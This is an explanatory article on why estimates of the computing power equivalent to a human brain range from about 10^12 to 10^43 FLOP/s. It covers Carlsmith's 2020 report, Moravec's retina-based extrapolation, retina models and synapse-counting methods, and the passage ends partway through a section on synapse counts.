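# Why estimates of the computing power equivalent to a human brain differ by many orders of magnitude

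## What is being estimated, and how far apart the estimates are

Estimates of the human brain's computing power try to measure it in operations per second, as engineers do for computers. Mathematicians, roboticists, neuroscientists and philosophers have made such estimates since the 1950s. Many wanted to know when computers would be fast enough to match human abilities, while others wanted to know how large a machine they would need to simulate a brain. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to about 10^43 operations per second. A single graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020 exceeds the lowest estimate a hundredfold. Reaching the highest would take more than 10^25 copies of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars.

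*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) explains in detail where these numbers come from. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He found no consensus among the more than 30 experts he consulted. He also found that people who quote a figure for the brain seldom explain exactly what it measures.

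### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It receives most of its inputs through dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends its output along a long fibre called the axon. The far end of the axon splits into many endings. Each ending forms a junction called a synapse with another cell, usually on a dendrite, across a gap of about 20 nanometres.

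Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms such as sodium and potassium different on the two sides, which creates a voltage. If that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump is the spike, an electrical signal that runs down the axon to its endings. There it can trigger the release of neurotransmitters, molecules that cross the gap to the receiving cell and bind to its receptors. The receptors cause other channels to open, which moves the receiving cell's voltage towards or away from its threshold. The arrival of one spike at one synapse, called a synaptic event, therefore makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Modellers often represent the expected size of that effect with one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity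 of both cells, and the brain probably stores much of what it learns in those changes.

Some signals in the brain do not follow this outline. Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue and alter whole groups of cells. Some neurons have direct electrical connections with their neighbours. Glia, the brain's other main class of cell, respond to neurons and can influence them. Thagard (2002) argued in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* that the brain's chemistry, including the work of proteins inside cells, is part of how it computes, and that nearly all computational models ignore it.

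The basic counts are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. The best available method of counting cells gives about 86 billion neurons, plus or minus 8 billion, and roughly as many other cells. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of the longer study, Carlsmith (2020) rounds the number of neurons to 10^11 and estimates 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. He thinks an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz is most plausible, whereas several earlier authors assumed 10 Hz and some assumed 100 Hz. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts.

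Establishing what all this activity achieves is much harder. Experimenters cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they cannot measure the full relation between its inputs and outputs in a living animal. Even very small nervous systems have been hard to simulate. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 Carlsmith knew of no simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efforts to reproduce brains in software, describes models that now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm but fall well short of simulating the complete animal.

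### FLOP/s, and what the unit leaves out

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as significant digits with an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. Nvidia's V100, the graphics processor mentioned above, manages about 10^14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku about 4×10^17. In applying the unit to a brain, Carlsmith assumes only that enough arithmetic could accomplish the same tasks, whether or not neurons do arithmetic themselves.

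Besides doing arithmetic quickly, a computer has to store the numbers it works on and deliver them to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The rate at which it can deliver them is its bandwidth. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large simulation of the brain, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights it required, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

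The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, observed that the ratio of memory to speed had stayed constant through the history of computing, at about one byte for each calculation per second. This gave him a reason to treat the two as a single quantity. The V100 has far less memory for its speed, with about 3×10^10 bytes on the chip, or one byte for every 3,000 or so FLOP/s. Carlsmith calculated that if each synapse needs about one byte, storing them all would take the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, even if a single V100 were fast enough to do the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the practice of simulation. They find that the main hardware obstacles to simulating brains on the scale of a mammal's are now memory and the connections between processors, and no longer raw processing power.

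Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are ample and estimates only how much arithmetic is needed. His figures alone are therefore not enough to establish that any particular machine could do what a brain does.

### The published figures

John von Neumann, the mathematician, estimated in 1958 that the nervous system takes in about 10^11 bits per second. Moravec came to the question from robotics. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits in the early 1970s and arriving at about 10^12 operations per second. His field thought the figure horribly pessimistic, since the computers available to AI researchers managed 10^6. He raised it to 10^13 in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and to 10^14 in *Robot* ten years later. (Carlsmith's review attaches the 10^14 to the 1988 book; Moravec's own history has the lower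 number there.)

Others counted events at synapses, including Merkle (1989) in *Brain limits*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas in 1996, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. Thagard counted proteins. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, published several figures in 2005 that rest on quite different reasoning. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a study from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, estimated the computing power a copy of the brain would need at successive levels of detail. Anders Sandberg later derived an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram gave a figure for a molecular simulation in a 2018 video.

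| Author and year | Method | Estimate, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | Counting synaptic events | 10^12 FLOP, converted from 10^14 bits |
| Moravec, 1988 | Scaling up from the retina by neuron count | 10^13 operations |
| Moravec, 1998 | Scaling up from the retina by volume | 10^14 instructions |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Scaling up from models of hearing and of the cerebellum | 10^14 to 10^15 "calculations" |
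| Carlsmith, 2020 | Weighing several methods | median near 10^15 FLOP |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation, groups of neurons | 10^15 FLOP |
| Merkle, 1989 | Counting synaptic events | 10^16 synapse operations |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Counting synaptic events | 10^17 operations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulation of a personality, upper bound | 10^19 "calculations" |
| Thagard, 2002 | Counting proteins as processors | 10^21 "calculations" |
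| Sandberg, 2016 | Ceiling from energy use | 2×10^22 irreversible operations |
| Markram, 2018 | Simulation of molecules | 4×10^29 FLOP |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation, single molecules | 10^43 FLOP |

The units in the last column are not interchangeable. Freitas estimated the traffic at synapses at 10^14 bits per second, then divided by 64, the length in bits of a number on the largest supercomputers of his day. That division accounts for almost two orders of magnitude of the difference between his estimate and those next to it in the table. Converting Merkle's synapse operations to FLOP requires an assumption about how many FLOP it takes to reproduce each operation, and the number could be one or a hundred. Even the conversion from instructions to FLOP is imprecise. Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two ratings across real computers and found a correlation of 0.79 between their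 logarithms, which is fairly strong but leaves a good deal of scatter.

Estimates also change when one author copies them from another. Thagard's estimate is 10^21 in Carlsmith's review and 10^23 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. The passage that Carlsmith quotes from Thagard also gives the product of a billion and 100 billion as 10^17, when it is 10^20. Jack Tuszynski's estimate, which treats protein filaments inside cells as computing elements, is 10^21 in one review and 10^28 in the other. A plot of all the estimates, which span 31 orders of magnitude, is therefore likely to contain errors of a few orders of magnitude from copying and arithmetic alone.

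### What "equivalent to a brain" can mean

A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the brain's computational power as the "number of operations per unit time performed by the adult brain", but it does not specify what counts as an operation. Spikes, synaptic events, and the opening and closing of ion channels could all reasonably be counted. Each second, a brain has far more synaptic events than spikes, and it opens and closes far more ion channels than it has synaptic events.

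Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. People can build bridges from bricks, so the question is reasonable, but it can't be answered until the person asking specifies what counts as equivalent. They might want a brick bridge of any design that carries the same traffic, a brick copy of every girder, or whatever bridge the local masons could build. Each could take a different number of bricks. Carlsmith sorts ways of talking about brain-equivalent computing in much the same way, with analogies to engineered computers as a fourth group.

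The loosest requirement is task performance, which means that the machine must turn the same inputs into outputs as good as a brain's, by any internal means. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing working code within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The machine's consciousness and personal identity are irrelevant. Moravec used a similar standard when he rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behaviour. The size of that computer depends on the best possible program, which is unknown. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head occupies a great many neurons for a long time, but a computer does it in a single FLOP. The effort a brain puts into a task can therefore be a very poor guide to the arithmetic the task needs. However, Paul Christiano, one of the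 experts Carlsmith consulted, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks about as efficiently as anything could and uses most of its resources in doing so. If he is right, evidence about the brain bears directly on the minimum computing power needed. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

A stricter requirement is that the machine also work the way a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer convincingly, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing.

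The level of detail chosen in that definition largely determines how much computing power a copy needs. A copy might have to reproduce every molecule, or it might only have to keep the division of labour between the two hemispheres and could do everything inside each of them by a quite different, more efficient method. Carlsmith found no principled way to choose the level, and he doubts that the brain has one privileged "algorithm" that would settle it. He gives the example of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that can run the video game *Donkey Kong*. To play the game the way the chip does, a copy could imitate its transistors, its logic gates or its larger functional blocks. All three are correct descriptions of the chip, but imitating each would take a different amount of computing power. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard analytical methods of neuroscience to a simulated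 6502. They could observe and alter everything in it, but the methods still failed to reveal how the chip organises its processing. Neuroscientists have far less access to brains, so they can hardly expect to identify the right level from their data alone.

Carlsmith tests definitions of this kind on a machine of known speed, the V100 GPU. A good measure of its computing capacity should give 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting the computation needed to simulate every transistor would give a far higher figure, because an 8-bit digital multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors, and a program that tracked each of them would use thousands of FLOP to reproduce one. This is a reason to doubt the largest numbers in the table. Emulating a brain molecule by molecule may likewise take a lot of computation because of the detail being copied, regardless of how much useful work the brain does.

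Someone interested in the future of AI may care more about whether anyone could produce a system than about how closely it resembles a brain. The relevant figure is then the computing power of systems that a real process could find, such as machine learning as engineers now practise it, or a search as powerful as evolution. Of these variants, Carlsmith prefers the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems able to do the tasks will use. This figure is the most relevant to forecasting, but it is very hard to estimate because it depends on what future training methods can achieve.

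His fourth group, the analogies with engineered computers, includes the bare "operations per second" of the EA Forum entry. He thinks most of these analogies reduce to one of the other questions when spelled out. He is less critical of one variant, the fewest FLOP/s that could match any useful work a perfect programmer with full use of the machine might make it do. For a V100 the answer is 10^14, as it should be. For a brain, the answer depends on whether programming means teaching it through speech and books or adjusting its cells directly.

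The estimates in the table differ partly because their authors answered different questions. Kurzweil's two entries are four to five orders of magnitude apart because his lower figures are for reproducing what regions of the brain do, and his higher one is for a simulation that preserves a personality. Moravec's 10^14 and Markram's 4×10^29 could also both be right, since a modest computer might match human abilities even if an exact molecular copy of a brain stays out of reach.

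### Enough, required, and the cost of training

Most brain-based estimates can at best establish how much computing is sufficient for the tasks a brain does, not how much is necessary. They are estimates of the computing needed to reproduce either the parts or the results of the one system known to do those tasks. Similarly, an engineer who studies an existing bridge might conclude that 100,000 bricks would do its job, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

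Two such estimates can differ a thousandfold and both be right, because if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, so is 10^18. They conflict only if someone claims that the larger amount is required. That claim is much harder to support, since it means ruling out every program that uses less computing, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith keeps the two claims separate. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 is required below 10 percent. The number in the table, his median of about 10^15, is a narrower estimate of the least computing needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role of its biological counterpart. He suspects that the tasks don't require such a detailed model.

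Sandberg and Bostrom's table lists the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail, and its top figure, 10^43 FLOP/s, is for following single molecules. They also report an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, where most participants seemed to expect that the necessary level of detail would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. People at such a workshop are hardly a neutral sample, but if even they stopped at 10^25, few people think the upper eighteen orders of magnitude in the published range are necessary.

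No one has proved that the brain's finer detail matters or that it doesn't, so experts' views depend a good deal on their starting assumptions. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, such as the neuroscientist Markus Meister, start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of *C. elegans*, thinks that with this much uncertainty one should plan for the most demanding case. Larson's rule makes sense for someone building an emulation, who must not leave out anything vital. It is less suitable for a best guess, because failing to rule out high requirements is only weak evidence that they are real.

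All the figures in the table are for the computing power needed to run a system that already exists. They exclude the computation needed to produce it through training, which in machine learning means running a program over and over on examples and adjusting it after each round. Researchers measure training computation as a total number of FLOP instead of a rate. ResNet-152, a program that recognises objects in pictures, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. On a V100 at full speed, the classification would take a ten-thousandth of a second and the training more than a day. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played almost five million games against itself in training.

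In 1998, Moravec pictured supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any computer that would fit in a robot, working through large sets of training examples and distilling the results into efficient programs for the robots to run. The example of ResNet-152 suggests that the factory would need more than 1,000 times the robot's computing power to finish training quickly. A computer of 10^15 FLOP/s might be fast enough to run a program with human abilities but far too slow to create it, so forecasters who start with a figure for the brain need a separate estimate of the computation needed for training.

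## Scaling up from the retina and other well-understood circuits

Researchers made several of the best-known estimates by starting from a small part of the brain whose work a computer program can already do. They multiplied the computing power the program uses by how many times larger the whole brain is. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It requires a circuit whose task scientists can state precisely, which rules out most of the brain. For example, researchers who record spikes in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, cannot tell which features of those spikes matter and which are side effects of how the cells work.

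Estimates of this kind usually scale up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Markus Meister, who studies it at the California Institute of Technology, explained why in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). Experimenters can fully control the retina's input because that input is light. The spikes the retina sends out are the source of all visual input to the brain, so experimenters also know they are measuring the right thing. Signals in the retina run almost entirely in one direction, whereas deeper regions are so heavily interconnected that a signal injected into one turns up in many others.

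According to Moravec, a human retina contains about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals to horizontal and bipolar cells, amacrine cells link these together, and about a million ganglion cells receive the resulting signals. Their axons form the optic nerve.

### Moravec's calculation

Each ganglion cell reports on one small patch of the image. Broadly, it signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring places or between one moment and the next. Robot vision programs make the same comparisons when they look for edges and movement, and Moravec had spent years writing such programs. He found that a single edge or motion detection takes about 100 computer instructions. He also judged that the retina processes about ten images per second, which is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. This gave him a figure for the whole retina:

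10^6 optic nerve fibres × 100 calculations per detection × 10 detections per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Hans Moravec scaled up from his estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. He put the human brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, which gave 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The rate of ten per second is open to question. Moravec acknowledged that people can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, though they no longer see separate images. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), Merkle assumed 100 per second. He took the ganglion cell's basic operation to be a comparison between the centre of its patch and the surrounding area, which takes about 100 additions. This gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure. But Merkle scaled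 up by the number of neurons, using 10^8 for the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 for the brain, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. With the modern count of about 10^11 neurons, his method gives 10^13.

Merkle described his result as in good agreement with Moravec's. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Merkle cited Moravec's book and thanked him for comments, and because Merkle's higher rate happens to offset his smaller scaling factor.

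Moravec looked for confirmation in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialised chips that made it equivalent, for chess, to a general-purpose computer running 3×10^12 instructions per second. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. However, nobody has measured that efficiency. If scaling up from the retina had given 10^16 instructions per second, an efficiency of 1/3,000 might have seemed just as plausible, so the chess match does little to confirm the estimate.

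A more serious objection is that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. When an object moves steadily across the view, ganglion cell activity shifts forward in the direction of travel, which makes up for the delay in turning light into nerve signals. If one flash is missing from a regular series, some cells fire when it was due. The retina also adapts to the level of light, which varies by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, while a spiking neuron can vary its output by only about two. Carlsmith lists these among the functions missing from Moravec's calculation and notes that others may remain undiscovered.

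Including adaptation to light in a retina model might not require much more computation. Meister told Open Philanthropy that a model with three variables reproduces this adaptation about 80 percent correctly. He thought that the straightforward processing from receptors to ganglion cells would take up most of the computation in a working retina model, with adaptation adding little.

### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

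Since Moravec's time, neuroscientists have modeled the retina by showing it images, recording the spikes of its ganglion cells, and training a neural network to predict the spikes from the images. The computation needed to run the network gives another estimate of the retina's computing power.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, showed salamander retinas 50 minutes of natural photographs. They changed the photograph every second and jittered it in between to imitate small eye movements. Their model of the retina is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. It has three layers, the fewest they thought might approximate the retina's stages of processing. Each of the first two layers has eight types of artificial cell, the smallest number that gave close to the best accuracy.

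A ganglion cell's responses to the same images vary somewhat from one showing to the next, which limits how well any model can predict them. Carlsmith, who worked from a 2019 version of the study, reports a correlation above 0.7 between the network's predictions and the recordings, compared with about 0.8 between repeated recordings from the retina. The network also reproduced effects it had not been trained on, including the anticipation of motion and the response to a missing flash. A simplified model with three pathways of two layers each was enough to reproduce the missing-flash response. So at least some of the functions that Moravec left out come from the same basic circuitry and do not each require a large addition to the computing estimate.

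Stephen Baccus of Stanford University, the senior author, gave the network's dimensions in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). The network's input is 40 successive frames of 50 × 50 pixels, each lasting 10 milliseconds. The first layer has 8 types of cell at 36 × 36 positions, and each cell's filter covers 15 × 15 pixels in all 40 frames. Each number in the filter requires one multiplication and one addition, so the layer takes about 1.87×10^8 FLOP. The second layer adds about 10^7, and the last layer, which combines the results into a prediction for one ganglion cell, adds about 10^4. The network repeats this 100 times a second, so it runs at about 2×10^10 FLOP/s.

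That is the cost of predicting a single ganglion cell. A second cell looking at the same patch can use the results of the first two layers, and needs only its own version of the last one, at about 10^6 FLOP/s. The cost per cell therefore falls steeply as more cells share the network:

| Ganglion cells sharing the network | FLOP/s for the network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a retina of 10^6 ganglion cells |
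|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0×10^10 | 2×10^10 | 2×10^16 |
| 10 (a typical experiment) | 2.0×10^10 | 2×10^9 | 2×10^15 |
| 676 (one per position in the second layer) | 2.04×10^10 | 3×10^7 | 3×10^13 |
| 2,500 (one per input pixel) | 2.24×10^10 | 9×10^6 | 9×10^12 |

The estimate varies about two-thousandfold depending on how many cells share the network, even though the network does the same computation. Carlsmith used 2,500 cells, which gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole retina, but he admitted he had no clear way to choose the number.

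Anatomy partly supports his choice. The first layer's filters are 15 pixels wide and cover 750 micrometres of retina, so the input patch is 2.5 millimetres across. If a human retina has a million ganglion cells and an area of about 2,500 square millimetres, a figure Carlsmith cites, then a patch that wide holds about 2,500 of the cells on average. The centre of the human retina would need a finer input, and therefore more computation, because its cells are much more crowded and pick out smaller details.

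In *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017) studied primates, whose retinas are a better guide to ours. Their recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one time step to the next, predicted responses to natural images better than generalised linear models, an established, simpler kind of statistical model. Carlsmith puts the networks' accuracy at around 80 percent of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's response that is consistent enough for a model to predict.

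The network he analyzed has two layers of 50 units and takes in a patch of 31 by 31 pixels. He counted a little over 50,000 multiplications, each with an addition, for every step of 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how to divide this among ganglion cells and assigned all of it to one, which puts the whole retina at 10^14 FLOP/s. Each cell could require less computation, depending on how much of the calculation the cells can share.

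Models of the retina keep improving, and researchers now train them on recordings from mice and marmosets as well as salamanders. As of 2026, even the best models fail to predict a substantial part of the explainable response, so we still don't know how large a network would have to be to match the retina completely.

### Doing the retina's job or matching its spikes

Moravec allowed 1,000 calculations per second for each ganglion cell, whereas the networks use 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s. Much of this gap may come from a difference in the task. Moravec estimated the computation needed to extract the same kind of information from an image, while the networks have to predict when particular cells will fire, including any quirks of timing that don't affect what the animal sees.

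Moravec's figure for the whole brain works out at about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that would reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without imitating each one.

The right standard depends on what receives the output. An artificial retina for a blind person has to send signals that their brain can interpret, so it must produce something close to the natural spikes. (Existing implants leave their users functionally blind, but Meister attributes this to the connection between electrodes and nerve fibres, and says people in the field generally agree that they could compute suitable spikes.) A robot's camera feeds another program, which can accept the information in whatever form is convenient.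 For task performance, the retina's exact spikes matter only if the rest of the system needs them. A brain emulation that represents individual neurons would have to reproduce them approximately.

A model can predict spikes accurately and still fail to do the retina's job. Baccus gave Open Philanthropy the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. The mistake might barely affect the model's correlation with the real retina, but it could get an animal killed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the salamander network could not distinguish an object moving against its background from a movement of the whole scene, a distinction that real ganglion cells make. Its training images had contained no separately moving objects, and new models trained on films of swimming fish gained the ability. The models had needed better examples, and there is no sign that they needed much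 more computing power.

Other gaps might take more computation to close. The networks take in small black-and-white images, and Baccus's group had not tested theirs in dim light or checked whether it reproduced the correlations between different cells' responses. Most of his colleagues think those correlations carry information. Carlsmith accepts that a complete model could need more FLOP/s than current ones.

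The networks may also use more arithmetic than their task requires. Every 10 milliseconds, a cell in the first layer of the salamander network processes 9,000 numbers covering the last 400 milliseconds of the scene. A program that kept a running summary of recent events could avoid much of that repetition. Baccus expected that building in some of the retina's known mechanisms would make the network simpler. The bioengineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counted at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, and arrived at a minimum of only 10^10 FLOP/s for the whole retina. Carlsmith also notes that some image classifiers, programs that name the objects in a picture, use about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. Their input is about 60 times as large as the salamander network's, and they probably perform some of the retina's functions.

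Moravec's 10^9 is therefore probably too low for everything the retina does, but perhaps not by much. Barak Pearlmutter, another of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. If they are, the omitted functions would have to take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as edge and motion detection for the total to match that of the networks. Carlsmith would find that somewhat surprising, and it is harder to believe because the models of adaptation and of the missing flash need so little computation.

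### From the retina to the whole brain

The second half of the calculation, multiplying up to the size of the brain, is also uncertain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, depending on whether the count for the retina includes its light-sensitive cells. It has perhaps 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Carlsmith applied each of these ratios, along with those for energy, mass and volume, to the three estimates for the retina:

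| Basis for scaling | Factor | From Moravec's 10^9 | From Maheswaranathan and colleagues' 10^13 | From Batty and colleagues' 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

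The results range from 10^12 to 10^20 operations per second. Five of those eight orders of magnitude come from the choice of retina model, and the other three from the choice of scaling factor.

Some of the scaling factors depend on uncertain measurements. In a later version of his argument, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, Moravec put the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier. Sarpeshkar puts the retina at 0.4 grams, which lowers the ratio to about 4,000 and would cut Moravec's estimate from 10^14 to 4×10^12. The ratio for synapses relies on Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith could not establish where that number came from.

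Even with perfect measurements, it would not be obvious which ratio of brain to retina to use. Moravec had to defend his choice in March 1998, when the journal that published his paper also published responses to it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) questioned whether computing power limited progress in AI. Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of the Oxford study of brain emulation, questioned the extrapolation from the retina. He argued that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure for a comparison of their volumes to mean anything. He preferred to count neurons, and put the ratio at 1,000 to 10,000.

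Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his correction reduces the brain-to-retina ratio, which lowers the brain estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13 and implies that Moravec's figure was too large. A separate calculation in the same commentary, based on counting spikes between groups of cortical neurons, gave a higher figure of 10^16.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy. Natural selection should therefore maximise useful computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He added that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He also rejected Sandberg's counting of spikes, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

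Moravec was probably right that the number of neurons is a poor basis for scaling. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 percent of its mass, and uses less than 10 percent of its energy. But volume is also flawed, because much of the brain's volume is long-distance wiring, which a thin sheet like the retina hardly needs. Synapses might be a better basis if a neuron with many synapses can do the work of dozens with few, and using them would raise his estimate to 10^14 or 10^15.

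All of these ratios assume that a piece of retina does about as much computation as an equal amount of brain, however that amount is measured. Moravec noted that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Because vision is important to survival, evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into most brain tissue, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina has to be thin and transparent to let light through, and evolution may have found better designs for the rest of the brain, which doesn't have that constraint. His estimate would then be too low. Sandberg suspected the latter, since the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and the retina is nearly flat.

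The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, differs from the retina in other ways that might make it take more computing power to model. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, and the cortex changes more with experience. Baccus thought feedback might be the trickiest difference. Signals pass back and forth between cortical regions, which could make the timing of individual spikes matter at a scale of one millisecond, while his network averages over ten. Baccus answered "maybe" when Carlsmith asked whether cortical neurons would take about as much computing power to model as retinal ones.

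He and Meister were nonetheless fairly sympathetic to the extrapolation. Meister pointed out that the retina is complex, with probably a hundred cell types and nearly every known neurotransmitter. He would accept scaling up from it as an upper limit, because he thinks the brain is often wasteful. Its synapses are noisy, so it uses many neurons to represent a quantity that a computer could store once. Baccus noted that many computations neuroscientists once attributed to the cortex happen first in the retina.

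Carlsmith treats the results based on the two networks, 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, as weak evidence that matching the brain takes more computing power than his other methods suggest. Even this may give the results too much weight as estimates of what the brain's tasks require, because much of the networks' arithmetic may go into matching spikes or into needless repetition.

### Hearing and the cerebellum

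Estimates that start from other circuits can help show whether the retina is a special case. In 2005, Kurzweil used a model of the brain regions that locate sounds. He estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. These regions contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by 1,000 and got 10^14. He also used a simulation of a piece of the cerebellum with 10,000 neurons, which took about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^15.

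Both results are close to Moravec's 10^14, but Kurzweil scaled up by the number of neurons, and Moravec by volume. Moravec would have got 10^12 to 10^13 if he had used neurons, so the results agree partly because the two used different ratios. Neuron count is also an especially awkward basis for scaling up from the cerebellum, because most of its cells are tiny granule cells with comparatively few synapses, and a typical neuron elsewhere in the brain might take far more computation to model. At 10,000 calculations per second for each of its 69 billion neurons, the cerebellum would need about 7×10^14. Since it makes up a tenth of the brain's volume, scaling by volume would give 7×10^15 for the whole brain, about seven times as much as scaling the same simulation by neurons.

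## Counting signals at synapses

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals passing between its neurons and decide how much arithmetic each one is worth. This covers the whole brain at once, so nobody has to choose a ratio between a retina and a brain or work out what each circuit is for. Merkle, Freitas, Bostrom and many others have used some version of it. It takes one multiplication:

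synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event = FLOP/s

The first two factors give the number of synaptic events per second. Carlsmith defends the approach on the ground that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can summarise the rest of the cell or leave it out. His low and high cases are:

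10^14 synapses × 0.1 Hz × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 Hz × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Two of the four orders of magnitude between the low and high estimates come from the last factor, which nobody can measure directly. Carlsmith separately counts the computation a neuron uses to turn its inputs into a spike. He counts no computation for a synapse when no spike is arriving, although a simulation that updates every synapse at every time step would need far more computation than he estimates.

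### How many synapses there are

A synapse is 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see one. Human synapses also begin to decay shortly after death. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, laboratories now map synapses by fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photographing each slice. Software then traces the cells from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Nobody has done this for a whole human brain, so researchers estimate the total by counting synapses in small samples and multiplying by volume.

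Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that the human cortex has about 3.3×10^14 synapses. He multiplied a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre by a volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres. Anatomists' counts of the density agree quite well, at 600 to 800 million, but the volume is less certain. One study of a single brain, using different methods, found about twice as much cortex. Combining that volume with the highest density would give nearly 8×10^14 synapses.

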